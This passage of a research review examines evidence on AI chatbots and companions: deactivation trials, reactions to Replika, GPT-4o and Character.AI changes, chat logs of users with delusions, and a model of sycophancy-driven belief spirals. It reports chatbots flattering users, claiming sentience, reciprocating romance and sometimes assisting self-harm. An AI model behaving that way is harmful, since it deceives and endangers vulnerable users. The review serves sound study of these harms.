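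The researchers interpret their results as a warning about people drifting from practical to emotional use. They acknowledge that they could not observe any drift because they did not ask about emotional use in 2024. They did not measure problematic use in 2024 either, so some participants may already have found their use hard to control when they reported strong motives. In that case, those motives would be a sign of an existing problem rather than an early warning of a new one.

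Few participants had a serious problem. The average score for problematic use was 1.62 out of 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. Those who dropped out after 2024 were more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so the follow-up may have missed some of the people most at risk. The results mostly describe differences between people with little or no problematic use, and they may not apply to people with serious problems.

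## What happens when access is removed

The trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and Fang gave people a chatbot and followed them for three or four weeks. That may be too short for habits to change as they might over longer use. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years, for example, may have stopped asking a colleague for help or calling her sister. Researchers can study established users by removing access for a random half of them and comparing their lives with those of the users who keep it.

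A study that removes a chatbot can miss harm that is slow to undo. If a user's friends drifted away during two years of use, a fortnight without the chatbot will not bring them back. The study can also record reactions that have little to do with earlier use, such as annoyance at losing a useful tool. The removal has to come from outside, since people may stop on their own because their lives have already improved. That may be why some Character.AI users in the year-long study by Zhang and colleagues had stopped using chatbots by the second survey.

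### Two weeks without AI assistants

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The comparison group gave up AI assistants for one day instead of none, partly so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study.

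In the table, β is the difference between the groups in standard deviations, after taking account of their starting scores.

| Outcome | β for 14 days compared with one day | p |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Feeling supported by other people | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Emotional state | No significant difference | – |
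| General psychological well-being | No significant difference | – |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break ended | −0.16 | 0.016 |

The effect on loneliness is small. With a difference of 0.10, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time.

In short daily surveys, the 14-day group also reported interacting with more people, and the gap widened over the fortnight. According to the abstract, they also spent significantly more time socialising. That gap grew from day to day too, but the average difference in time was not significant (p = 0.077). The two groups spent similar amounts of time working.

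Participants' accounts suggest how giving up ChatGPT could lead to more company. Some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues instead of asking the chatbot. Only 7.7% of the written answers explicitly described turning to people for help or interaction in this way, and 18.8% described seeking more contact in general. Similar shares reported little or no change in social life (42.3%) and an improvement (41.5%).

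The effect was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Judging by the published coefficients, loneliness fell by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the one-day group among people whose accounts were one standard deviation older than average, and hardly at all among people whose accounts were one standard deviation newer. The effect did not depend on how many minutes a day people used AI. This pattern would fit with habits changing slowly over months or years, but account age was not randomly assigned, and early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs, their age or how easily they find company.

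Productivity was the most frequent use of AI for 84.4% of participants in this trial, a fifth had never used AI socially, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3.2% of the collected conversations. The trial therefore did not test AI companionship. It provides the best evidence so far that chatbots can displace human contact, but that contact was probably mostly practical. Someone who stops asking ChatGPT about spreadsheets can ask a colleague instead, but someone who talks to Replika at midnight because nobody else is awake may have no one else to talk to, and losing access might leave them lonelier.

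### Paid abstention and missing answers

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks. People who make an effort to abstain may expect to feel more connected, pay more attention to their conversations, or report the improvement they think the researchers want. Using a one-day break as the comparison reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because one day is obviously a smaller sacrifice. Emotional state did not change significantly, which is slight evidence against a general tendency to give more positive answers.

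The researchers only accepted people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This probably excluded many of those most attached to a chatbot, since someone who regards one as a partner may refuse that sum. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group. The bonus gave people a reason to hide lapses that the extension could not detect, such as using another company's app on a phone. Among those who completed the last survey of the two-week period, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group had complied fully. Zhao and colleagues compared people by the group they were assigned to, so undetected lapses would tend to make the effect look smaller.

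Attrition is a more serious concern. After two weeks, 85.9% of the 14-day group answered the survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the 14-day group had more money at stake. If contented people in the one-day group were the most likely to drop out, those who remained would look lonelier than the whole group was, and the long break would look more helpful than it was. Giving more weight to respondents who resembled the dropouts produced similar estimates, but this corrects only for traits the researchers measured.

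Two weeks later, 442 people remained in the study, about 76% of the 14-day group and 66% of the one-day group. The difference in loneliness between the groups was larger at that point, but this does not establish that the benefit grew, because the researchers used a different statistical model and had data from fewer people. It was also unclear whether everyone had gone back to their old habits. The 14-day group reported using AI less than the one-day group, but usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference.

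The team had chosen a sample size that could detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations. A significant effect well below the size a study was designed to detect is more likely to be an overestimate, although repeated surveys made this estimate more precise. The team had registered loneliness as an outcome in advance, which makes a chance result less likely. OpenAI helped pay the participants but had no part in the design or analysis.

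### Changes made by companies

No comparable trial has taken companions away from people attached to them. Companies have done so, and researchers can treat some of these changes as natural experiments, in which an outside event alters people's circumstances. The timing of a product change does not depend on how an individual user is feeling, so a sudden rise in distress afterwards is unlikely to be a coincidence. But a company usually makes the change for everyone at once, which leaves no randomly chosen group of unaffected users for comparison.

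The best-studied case began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how companions that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

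In 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023, the daily share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points after the change. It had fallen by about 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by about 4 points around a different Replika update in June 2023. A seasonal pattern or a general dislike of updates is therefore unlikely to explain the rise.

The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 0.13% of posts before the change (4 of 3,072) to 0.65% after it (63 of 9,721). The number of posts per day also quadrupled, so some of the increase may have come from distressed people who had previously only read the forum, rather than from regular posters who became distressed. De Freitas and colleagues write in the abstract that the change triggered worse mental health, but they acknowledge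 in the paper that the Reddit data cannot establish causation.

In one experiment, 320 users of companion apps imagined an update to their app. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold expected to mourn it far more than those who imagined no change (51 versus 8 on a 100-point scale). The figure dropped to 39 if they could switch back to the old version. Because participants were randomly assigned, the difference shows that the imagined coldness caused the expected grief. But people do not always predict their feelings well. Participants in De Freitas's earlier experiments, for example, expected a chatbot to leave them lonelier than it did.

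Losing access to a general-purpose chatbot can provoke similar reactions. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025. When it replaced the model with GPT-5 that August, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and the company restored GPT-4o within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks.

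These figures do not measure how many users grieved. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, and Lai notes that people may express feelings more dramatically in public. Some of the anger was about losing a choice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a much larger analysis of the same movement, 15% of the classifiable posts were mainly about experiences with GPT-4o and 10% were about users' rights and the governance of AI. Someone might want the old model back because it felt like a friend or wrote better stories, or because they were paying for it.

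OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the decision. Some business and education customers kept limited access until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. However, 0.1% of 500 million users would be half a million people, and the figure does not measure how attached they were.

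Character.AI deliberately restricted minors' access to try to protect users. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that the company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit in stages. The company was facing questions from regulators and several lawsuits, including at least one connected to a teenager's suicide. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for some of the families, called the change a "good first step" but said the company had not addressed the possible psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent.

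Some users made a similar objection. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, includes one account saying that many teenagers used the apps for comfort, creativity and getting through hard moments. Such accounts show what some teenagers valued, but not whether they were better or worse off a few months later. Neither this study nor the research on Reddit forums compared users just under 18, who lost access, with those just over 18, who kept it, although the age limit makes this an unusually good comparison.

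Character.AI's remaining users now face a change of owner. The company, which is in bankruptcy proceedings, said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Existing users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s will transfer. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that 42 attorneys general had tried to stop the auction. The sale still needs a court's approval at a hearing on 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of that month. The buyer is also acquiring the AI models, so the characters need not change immediately, but it could later replace the models or alter what the characters remember.

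### Nineteen disruptions compared

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) looks for a common pattern across cases like these. It lists 30 changes on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, including those at Replika, ChatGPT and Character.AI. Eleven were shutdowns or withdrawals of a companion or model. Safety or legal compliance was a reason for 15 of the 30, and business circumstances for 11.

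For the 19 changes with a clear date and enough discussion, the team collected 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after. Automated classifiers estimated how many expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts. The researchers then used an interrupted time-series model, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far the later posts depart from it:

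expected level = earlier level and trend + jump on the day of the change + change in trend × days since

The model also adjusted for posts in forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, to allow for other events that might have affected Reddit users' moods.

On average, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had expressed anxiety before, a 10.1% rise in odds would bring the number to about 22. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for suicidal thoughts runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The researchers did not find a clear average increase in loneliness or depression.

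Stress then declined by about 0.4% a day compared with the earlier trend. At that rate, the initial rise would have disappeared after about 15 days, just after the observation period ended. This fits a short period of distress, but two weeks of data cannot show whether a small group of users remained distressed for months.

Reactions were worse when a change took away something that supported the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to role-play romance. After these changes, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a factor about 46% larger than after changes that left the relationship intact, and the odds of loneliness by a factor about 35% larger. The factor for loneliness was about 49% larger when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version. This suggests companies could reduce distress by helping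 users through a change. But the comparison is based on 19 events, and companies that offer help may also handle the rest of the change better.

The average reaction is probably weaker than it looks because of how Do and colleagues selected events. They included a change only if there was a record of users reacting badly to it, except when users had lost access entirely. They also measured the mood of whole forums, so they could not tell whether the same people became more distressed or distressed people started posting more. The classifiers only detect language, so they cannot diagnose anyone.

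### Grief and the value of earlier use

People can grieve the loss of an AI companion whether it helped or harmed them. Suppose Nadia and Paul each lose one, and nothing else in their lives changes. The table gives invented loneliness scores, where higher means lonelier.

| | Before having a companion | While using it | A week after losing it | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
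| Paul | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 |

The companion made Nadia less lonely and Paul lonelier, but a researcher who observed them only from shortly before they lost it to the week after would record the same rise of 0.5 in both. The Reddit studies have the same limitation, since they mostly cover the weeks around each change. They provide reasonable evidence that losing a companion distresses some people, but almost none about whether having one had been good for them.

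The same applies to the separation distress in Kirk's trial, which was higher with warm chatbots even though they had not improved people's health. Strong distress does suggest that the bond mattered to the person, and it may be a reason to withdraw a companion gradually, even if withdrawing it is the right decision.

One Reddit user's account shows that people can grieve for a companion app even when they believe it was harming them. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who role-played as a prince protected by a female knight. The game gave him peace and comfort, but he was spending more and more time on it and thinking about it constantly. He decided he was better off without the app and uninstalled it, then felt empty and broken.

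Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied posts in five Reddit forums about the end of relationships with AI companions. People who had ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure than people who lost it because a company changed or withdrew the companion. Choosing to leave may make the loss easier, but people may also be more likely to leave once they are ready to. Those who thought a change might be reversible often kept trying to repair the companion. The researchers link this to ambiguous loss, a term from grief psychology for losing someone who is neither fully present nor fully gone. They consider Character.AI's restriction on minors necessary, but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell".

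Many users also replace the companion they have lost, which makes the longer-term effects of removal harder to study. China issued rules on humanlike AI services in April 2026, and several companies restricted or withdrew companions before the rules took effect in July. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 89 posts about these changes on the social network RedNote and more than 3,000 comments and replies. Some users moved to another service or tried to rebuild their companion from saved conversations, but these did not always restore the shared memories or familiar manner. The posts cannot show how common this was. A user who moves to another app has lost a particular companion but still has AI companionship, so her later loneliness would not show what life without it is like.

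Zhao's participants, by contrast, gave up nearly all AI assistants but probably lost little they would mourn. They had agreed to the break, knew when it would end and mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Their reduced loneliness therefore does not contradict the distress on Reddit or show that Replika or GPT-4o users would have felt better after two weeks without their companions.

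## Chat logs from users who report serious harm

A harm that affects one user in several thousand would probably not show up in any of the trials or surveys described so far. Moore and colleagues instead analysed the chat logs of 19 people who had come to harm, by their own account or their family's. All 19 logs contained signs of delusional thinking, which means firmly holding a belief despite strong evidence against it.

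Some of the users answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Together they supplied 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The logs with dated messages each covered between 11 months and almost three years.

Some of the bonds grew out of practical or creative tasks. One person asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another fell in love with a character from a screenplay they had been writing with the chatbot. Nine logs involved supposed scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved the idea that the chatbot was sentient.

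### What the messages contained

The researchers read through the logs and drew up 28 codes, each describing something a user or chatbot might do in a message. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted every message, with the three previous messages as context.

| What the message contained | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one of six markers of sycophancy | Over 80% of chatbot messages |
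| A claim that the user or their ideas had great significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| A summary of what the user had just said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| A claim or hint that the chatbot was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| Delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

The first figure overstates sycophancy as this report defines it, because it includes summaries of the user's words even when they are accurate and contain no praise. In more than a third of their messages, the chatbots told users that their ideas would change history, which is a much clearer case of sycophancy.

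Two of the 19 people supplied almost half of the messages, so those two affect the percentages far more than the others do. When Moore and colleagues weighted participants equally, the share of chatbot messages with a marker of sycophancy fell to just over 70%.

To check the language model's work, people coded 560 of the messages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.57. The human raters' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.61. But the model applied the codes too freely. In a random sample of 280 messages, it found a match in 49 messages, while the majority of human raters found a match in only 25. Some of the percentages in the table may therefore be well above what human readers would have found.

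Two researchers checked every message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56% of the suicidal messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in response to about 10%. They discouraged violence in response to only 17% of the violent messages. One of the 19 users died by suicide. These messages may come from only a few people, so the percentages are a poor guide to how chatbots generally respond to users in crisis, but they show that safeguards sometimes failed when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts.

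The study has no comparison group. Tests by Jain's and Bhattacharjee's teams found frequent sycophancy in replies to ordinary requests, so a high rate in these logs does not distinguish people who came to harm from people who did not. All 19 logs showed signs of delusions because the study excluded logs without them.

### Affection and longer conversations

All 19 users expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbots, which often responded in kind. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

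Conversations also tended to go on for longer after either side expressed affection. The researchers estimated how much longer with a regression of this form:

log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message has the code, 0 if not) + c × position in the conversation

The coefficient b compares how much of a conversation remains after messages with a given code and after messages without it. The remainder was more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest and more than 50% longer after claims of sentience.

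Affection came before the extra messages, but this does not show that it caused them. Someone who is enjoying a conversation is more likely both to say something affectionate and to keep talking. Some people may also be both more romantic and more talkative than others in all their conversations.

A third possible explanation is that the model measures a message's position as a fraction of the whole conversation. The halfway point leaves 10 messages in a 20-message conversation but 500 in a 1,000-message one. If users never expressed love in the first 100 messages, every declaration of love would come from a conversation longer than that, and would seem to predict many more messages even if it had no effect on anyone.

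Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could either promote heavy use or result from it. Randomly assigning how a chatbot responds to them would separate the two explanations. De Freitas and colleagues used random assignment in this way to study how chatbots reply when a user says goodbye.

### How true facts can support a false belief

Chat logs show agreement and delusion occurring together, but not how one might lead to the other. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, built a mathematical model of one possible route. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, which means that she changes her beliefs by exactly the amount the evidence seems to justify:

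new odds = old odds × (chance of this fact if the belief is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose Maya wonders whether her friends are avoiding her. They are not, but she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that they are, or odds of 1 to 1. In the paper's settings, a fact would point towards avoidance 60% of the time if they were avoiding her and 40% of the time if they were not. A worrying fact, such as an unanswered message, therefore multiplies her odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and a reassuring one, such as an invitation, divides them by 1.5.

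| Worrying facts minus reassuring ones | Odds that her friends are avoiding her | Maya's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 | 92% |
| 12 | 129.7 | 99% |

In each round, Maya tells the chatbot whether she thinks her friends are avoiding her. The more confident she is that they are, the more likely she is to say so. The chatbot then draws two facts and reports one. An impartial chatbot chooses which one to report at random, so 40% of the facts she hears are worrying, and over time she will almost certainly learn the truth.

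Suppose a sycophantic chatbot can choose between two facts, each with an independent 40% chance of being worrying, and reports whichever better supports what the user has just said. If she has said she is worried about her friends, she hears a worrying fact unless both are reassuring, so the chance is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. If she has said that her friends are probably just busy, she hears a worrying fact only if both are worrying, so the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%.

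What Maya says now affects which facts she hears, and those facts affect what she says next. At 50% confidence, she hears worrying facts 40% of the time on average, the same as with the impartial chatbot. But once her confidence passes about 71%, more than half of the facts she hears are worrying, and her belief tends to strengthen. An early run of three worrying facts is enough to take her past that point.

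Everything the chatbot has told her is true. Her mistake is to treat each fact as a random sample of her friends' behaviour, when the chatbot selected it to agree with her. With these settings and a conversation of unlimited length, about 15% of users like Maya would eventually become 99% sure of the false belief, compared with under 1% of those with an impartial chatbot. Many of the others would reach the truth sooner, because the chatbot would support their correct guesses too.

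Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. A chatbot that never said anything false and was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies still significantly increased the share of simulated users who became 99% sure of a false belief. That share reached half when the chatbot was always sycophantic and could also invent facts.

Simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and tried to work out how often it was, were much less likely to become deluded, but some still did. They quickly came to distrust a chatbot that constantly invented agreeable facts. A chatbot that only selected agreeable facts that were true was more dangerous to them because it was harder to detect.

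### What the model assumes

The paper describes its ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a sycophantic chatbot. That is true only of people who, like the simulated user, have no other source of information about the question. The real Maya could call a friend. She might give little weight to a chatbot's opinion of people it has never met, or have known her friends long enough not to worry about a few unanswered messages. In the model, too, a user who starts out more confident of the truth is less likely to spiral.

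Isolation would make a real person more like the simulated one, because someone who discusses a worry only with a chatbot hears only the facts it selects. The simulation leaves out attachment, which might make a user less willing to doubt the chatbot, and lack of sleep, which can worsen many mental illnesses.

The model's "delusion" also differs from the clinical kind, because the simulated user would change her mind if she heard enough evidence against her belief, whereas a person with a clinical delusion typically would not. The model therefore better explains how someone could become convinced of a bad idea than how they could develop psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality and may have delusions or hallucinations. It shows that agreement alone can produce false confidence, but not how often this happens.

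### Cases without a denominator

Working out how common a harm is requires two numbers:

rate of harm = users harmed / all users

Moore's study provides 19 cases but no total number of users, so it cannot show how common serious harm is. More cases alone would not solve this problem. Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300, but 300 cases among a million users would be a rate a thousand times higher than 300 among a billion. Many other cases may also have gone unreported.

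*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 accounts of harm, about half from users themselves and half from partners, relatives and others. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20% of cases, slightly ahead of creativity or leisure. The median length of use was 12 months among the 64 people for whom it was known. Of the 102 accounts that involved delusions, 46% included a belief that AI was conscious. Clinicians might use these results to decide what to ask about, but because people chose whether to respond, the results cannot show whether companionship is riskier than other uses.

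Even a complete count of cases would not show how many were caused by chatbots, because some users would have become ill anyway. Suppose 3 in every 10,000 adults develop a first psychosis each year, whether or not they use a chatbot. Among 100 million users, that would be 30,000 people a year, and many of them would have discussed their delusions with a chatbot. Journalists could find thousands of alarming chat logs even if chatbots were harmless. If chatbots raised the risk by a tenth, they would cause 3,000 extra cases a year, and nobody could pick these out by reading the logs.

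### Psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Hospital records allow researchers to count recorded cases within a known group of patients. Olsen and colleagues searched the notes of 53,974 patients who had used psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for 38 of these patients. Eleven of the 38 cases mainly involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders.

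The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the total, but this is not the rate of harm, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the notes probably missed many cases. The search also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their condition or feel less lonely. Staff may have been less likely to record such uses because they rarely call for treatment. The researchers state that the notes are not evidence that chatbots caused the harm.

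A larger study from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee improves on this one by looking more closely at psychosis. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that Bergson and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026. They classed 28 patients, or about 1 in 7,700, as having "AI psychosis", or psychosis linked to chatbot use.

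The study's main advantage is that it separated these patients from others who only had delusions *about* AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Of these, 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot. A keyword search alone would have mixed the three groups together.

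Of the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI. In 64% of the AI psychosis cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and it rarely seemed to have set off new ones. The raters based these judgements on clinicians' notes, using categories that nobody has clinically validated.

Psychiatric News also reports that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after that date, so if the cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have appeared after the release. GPT-4o's sycophancy could explain the difference, but so could the growing number of chatbot users and clinicians' growing awareness of the problem.

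Psychiatrists' impressions differ. The Vanderbilt team began its study after noticing more patients with delusions about AI. John Torous, a psychiatrist in Boston, had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but said in *What to make of AI psychosis* (Harvard Gazette, 2026) that what he saw in clinics was "very different". If cases are as rare as they appear in the Vanderbilt records, a clinician could easily see several or none by chance.

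### Estimates from ChatGPT conversations

Unlike hospitals, companies can count all of a chatbot's users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates what share of users show signs of acute distress in a given week. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, using the figure of 800 million weekly users that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive.

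| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. The 0.07% for psychosis or mania covers a week of ChatGPT use, while the identical share of Danish patients covers almost three years of psychiatric notes, so the match is a coincidence.

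These estimates are uncertain because the signs are so rare. Suppose 100 in every million users show signs of psychosis, and an automated system detects 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. Among a million users, it would flag about 1,090 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly, and the estimated rate would be about 11 times the true one. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its figures may change as its methods improve, but the announcement gives no error rate for the detection system.

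Even an accurate count would include people who would have been just as distressed without ChatGPT, and OpenAI had no similar group of non-users to compare them with. Weekly figures also cannot show whether the same people remain distressed for months or different people are counted each week.

The estimates are more useful for deciding how much effort to put into safer replies. Even if only a tenth of the people flagged for suicidal planning were at risk, about 120,000 at-risk people would be using ChatGPT each week. A company can reduce harm to these users without knowing whether its product contributed to their distress.

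### When the illness comes first

Emerging illness could also explain why people with delusions often use chatbots heavily. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and feel that ordinary events have a hidden meaning. A chatbot is available at any hour and will discuss that meaning for as long as the person likes. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that such patients are "hungry for answers". People with mania often talk far more than usual, which could produce a long chat log within days.

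The content of the delusions does not show that a chatbot caused them either. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, notes that people with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 paper about patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them. A patient who might once have believed that a radio was sending him messages may now believe that ChatGPT is. Unlike a radio, though, a chatbot can answer him, agree and add details.

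Illness may therefore lead to heavy use, which then makes the illness worse. The Vanderbilt results fit this explanation best, since most patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode and the chatbot usually seemed to have amplified existing symptoms. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. A chatbot that makes an episode longer or more severe could still do serious harm, particularly if its advice conflicts with the patient's treatment.

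Some cases of psychosis may have begun with chatbot use. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old who developed psychosis for the first time while using a chatbot. They note that it is unclear how many reported cases are new illnesses and how many are existing ones that got worse. Even a first episode may not be a new illness, because milder symptoms often appear months before anyone seeks treatment.

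Comparing dated chat logs with medical records could help show whether illness or heavy chatbot use came first. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study in which researchers from the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford would do this for UCSF patients. If patients' messages became disorganised or suspicious before their use increased, illness probably came first. If heavy use came first, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause, although another factor, such as job loss or drug use, could still have led to both.

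## What has not been measured and the studies that could measure it

The planned Californian study of psychosis would show little about how most users change after a year or two with an agreeable chatbot that remembers them. The table lists the largest gaps and a study design that could address each.

| Unanswered question | Possible design |
|---|---|
| Do sycophancy and memory together change people over a year or more? | Randomised trial of four chatbots, with a group that has none |
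| How does companionship affect people who choose it for themselves? | Randomised encouragement to stop |
| How do particular features affect a product's users? | Long-term holdout groups and staggered releases |
| How do AI companions affect adolescents' social development? | Repeated surveys over several years, with donated chat logs |
| Do chatbots cause rare harms such as psychosis? | Linked health records and case-control studies |

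### Outcomes that researchers have not followed

Most studies have asked users how lonely, supported or satisfied they feel. Spending a year with a companion that rarely disagrees may first change how users treat people who disagree with them, but none of the year-long studies measured this.

Researchers could test tolerance of disagreement by pairing each participant with a trained stranger who takes the opposite view on something the participant cares about. The measures would be whether the participant asks questions, how soon they end the conversation, and whether they would talk to the stranger again.

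It takes longer to observe whether people repair a conflict. Cheng's team found that a sycophantic reply made people less willing to make amends, but their willingness that day does not show how the quarrel ends. A long study could ask participants about new quarrels every week and check a month later who had apologised and whether the two people were still speaking.

A study could measure whether people form new relationships by asking participants to list everyone they had confided in or spent free time with in the past month, then asking them again a year later. The number of hours spent with other people cannot show whether any of those people are new, and a loneliness questionnaire might show no change in someone who had lost two old friends and made two new ones.

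Partners and friends could report changes that users do not notice. A man who has become quicker to take offence may think he is patient, especially if his chatbot agrees. Partners and relatives contributed to the collection of 185 accounts of harm, but they came forward because something had gone wrong. Regular ratings from people close to ordinary users would largely avoid this selection bias.

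Such ratings would still miss isolated users who have nobody to nominate, and a partner who resents the chatbot might blame it for an ordinary bad month. Partners would also have to consent, and inviting them could reveal chatbot use that the user has kept secret.

### Sycophancy and memory in the same trial

No published trial appears to have varied sycophancy and persistent memory together for more than a few weeks. Kirk's month-long trial came closest, because it randomly assigned both memory and relationship-seeking, but its warmer chatbots were also more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues varied sycophancy for three weeks using chatbots with no memory.

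Memory could make sycophancy last longer. Normally, a chatbot agrees with an opinion right after the user states it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for chatbots with memory, points out that a memory system can bring the opinion back in a later conversation without the user repeating it. If a woman once wrote in anger that her sister never listens, that belief might shape the chatbot's advice about a family wedding the following year.

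A 2 × 2 trial could test the combination by randomly assigning people to one of four chatbots. The table gives invented loneliness scores after 12 months, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Less sycophantic chatbot | 2.20 | 2.15 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 2.25 | 2.40 |

In this example, sycophancy adds 0.05 points of loneliness without memory and 0.25 with it. The difference, 0.20, is called the interaction. A trial of sycophancy without memory would have found only a slight harm, and a trial of memory with the less sycophantic chatbot would have found a slight benefit, but neither could have measured the interaction.

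All four chatbots would need to be equally warm. The researchers would also have to check that memory was not making the "less sycophantic" chatbot more sycophantic. When Pulipaka and colleagues turned memory off in five models, the average failure rate on their deliberately difficult tests was about 30%, far lower than with memory on. Even that figure may be too high, because the AI judge was given the stored beliefs when the models it was grading were not. If memory had a similar effect in the trial, the researchers could not separate the effect of being remembered from the effect of being agreed with. They could measure the size of this problem by regularly testing the chatbots' replies.

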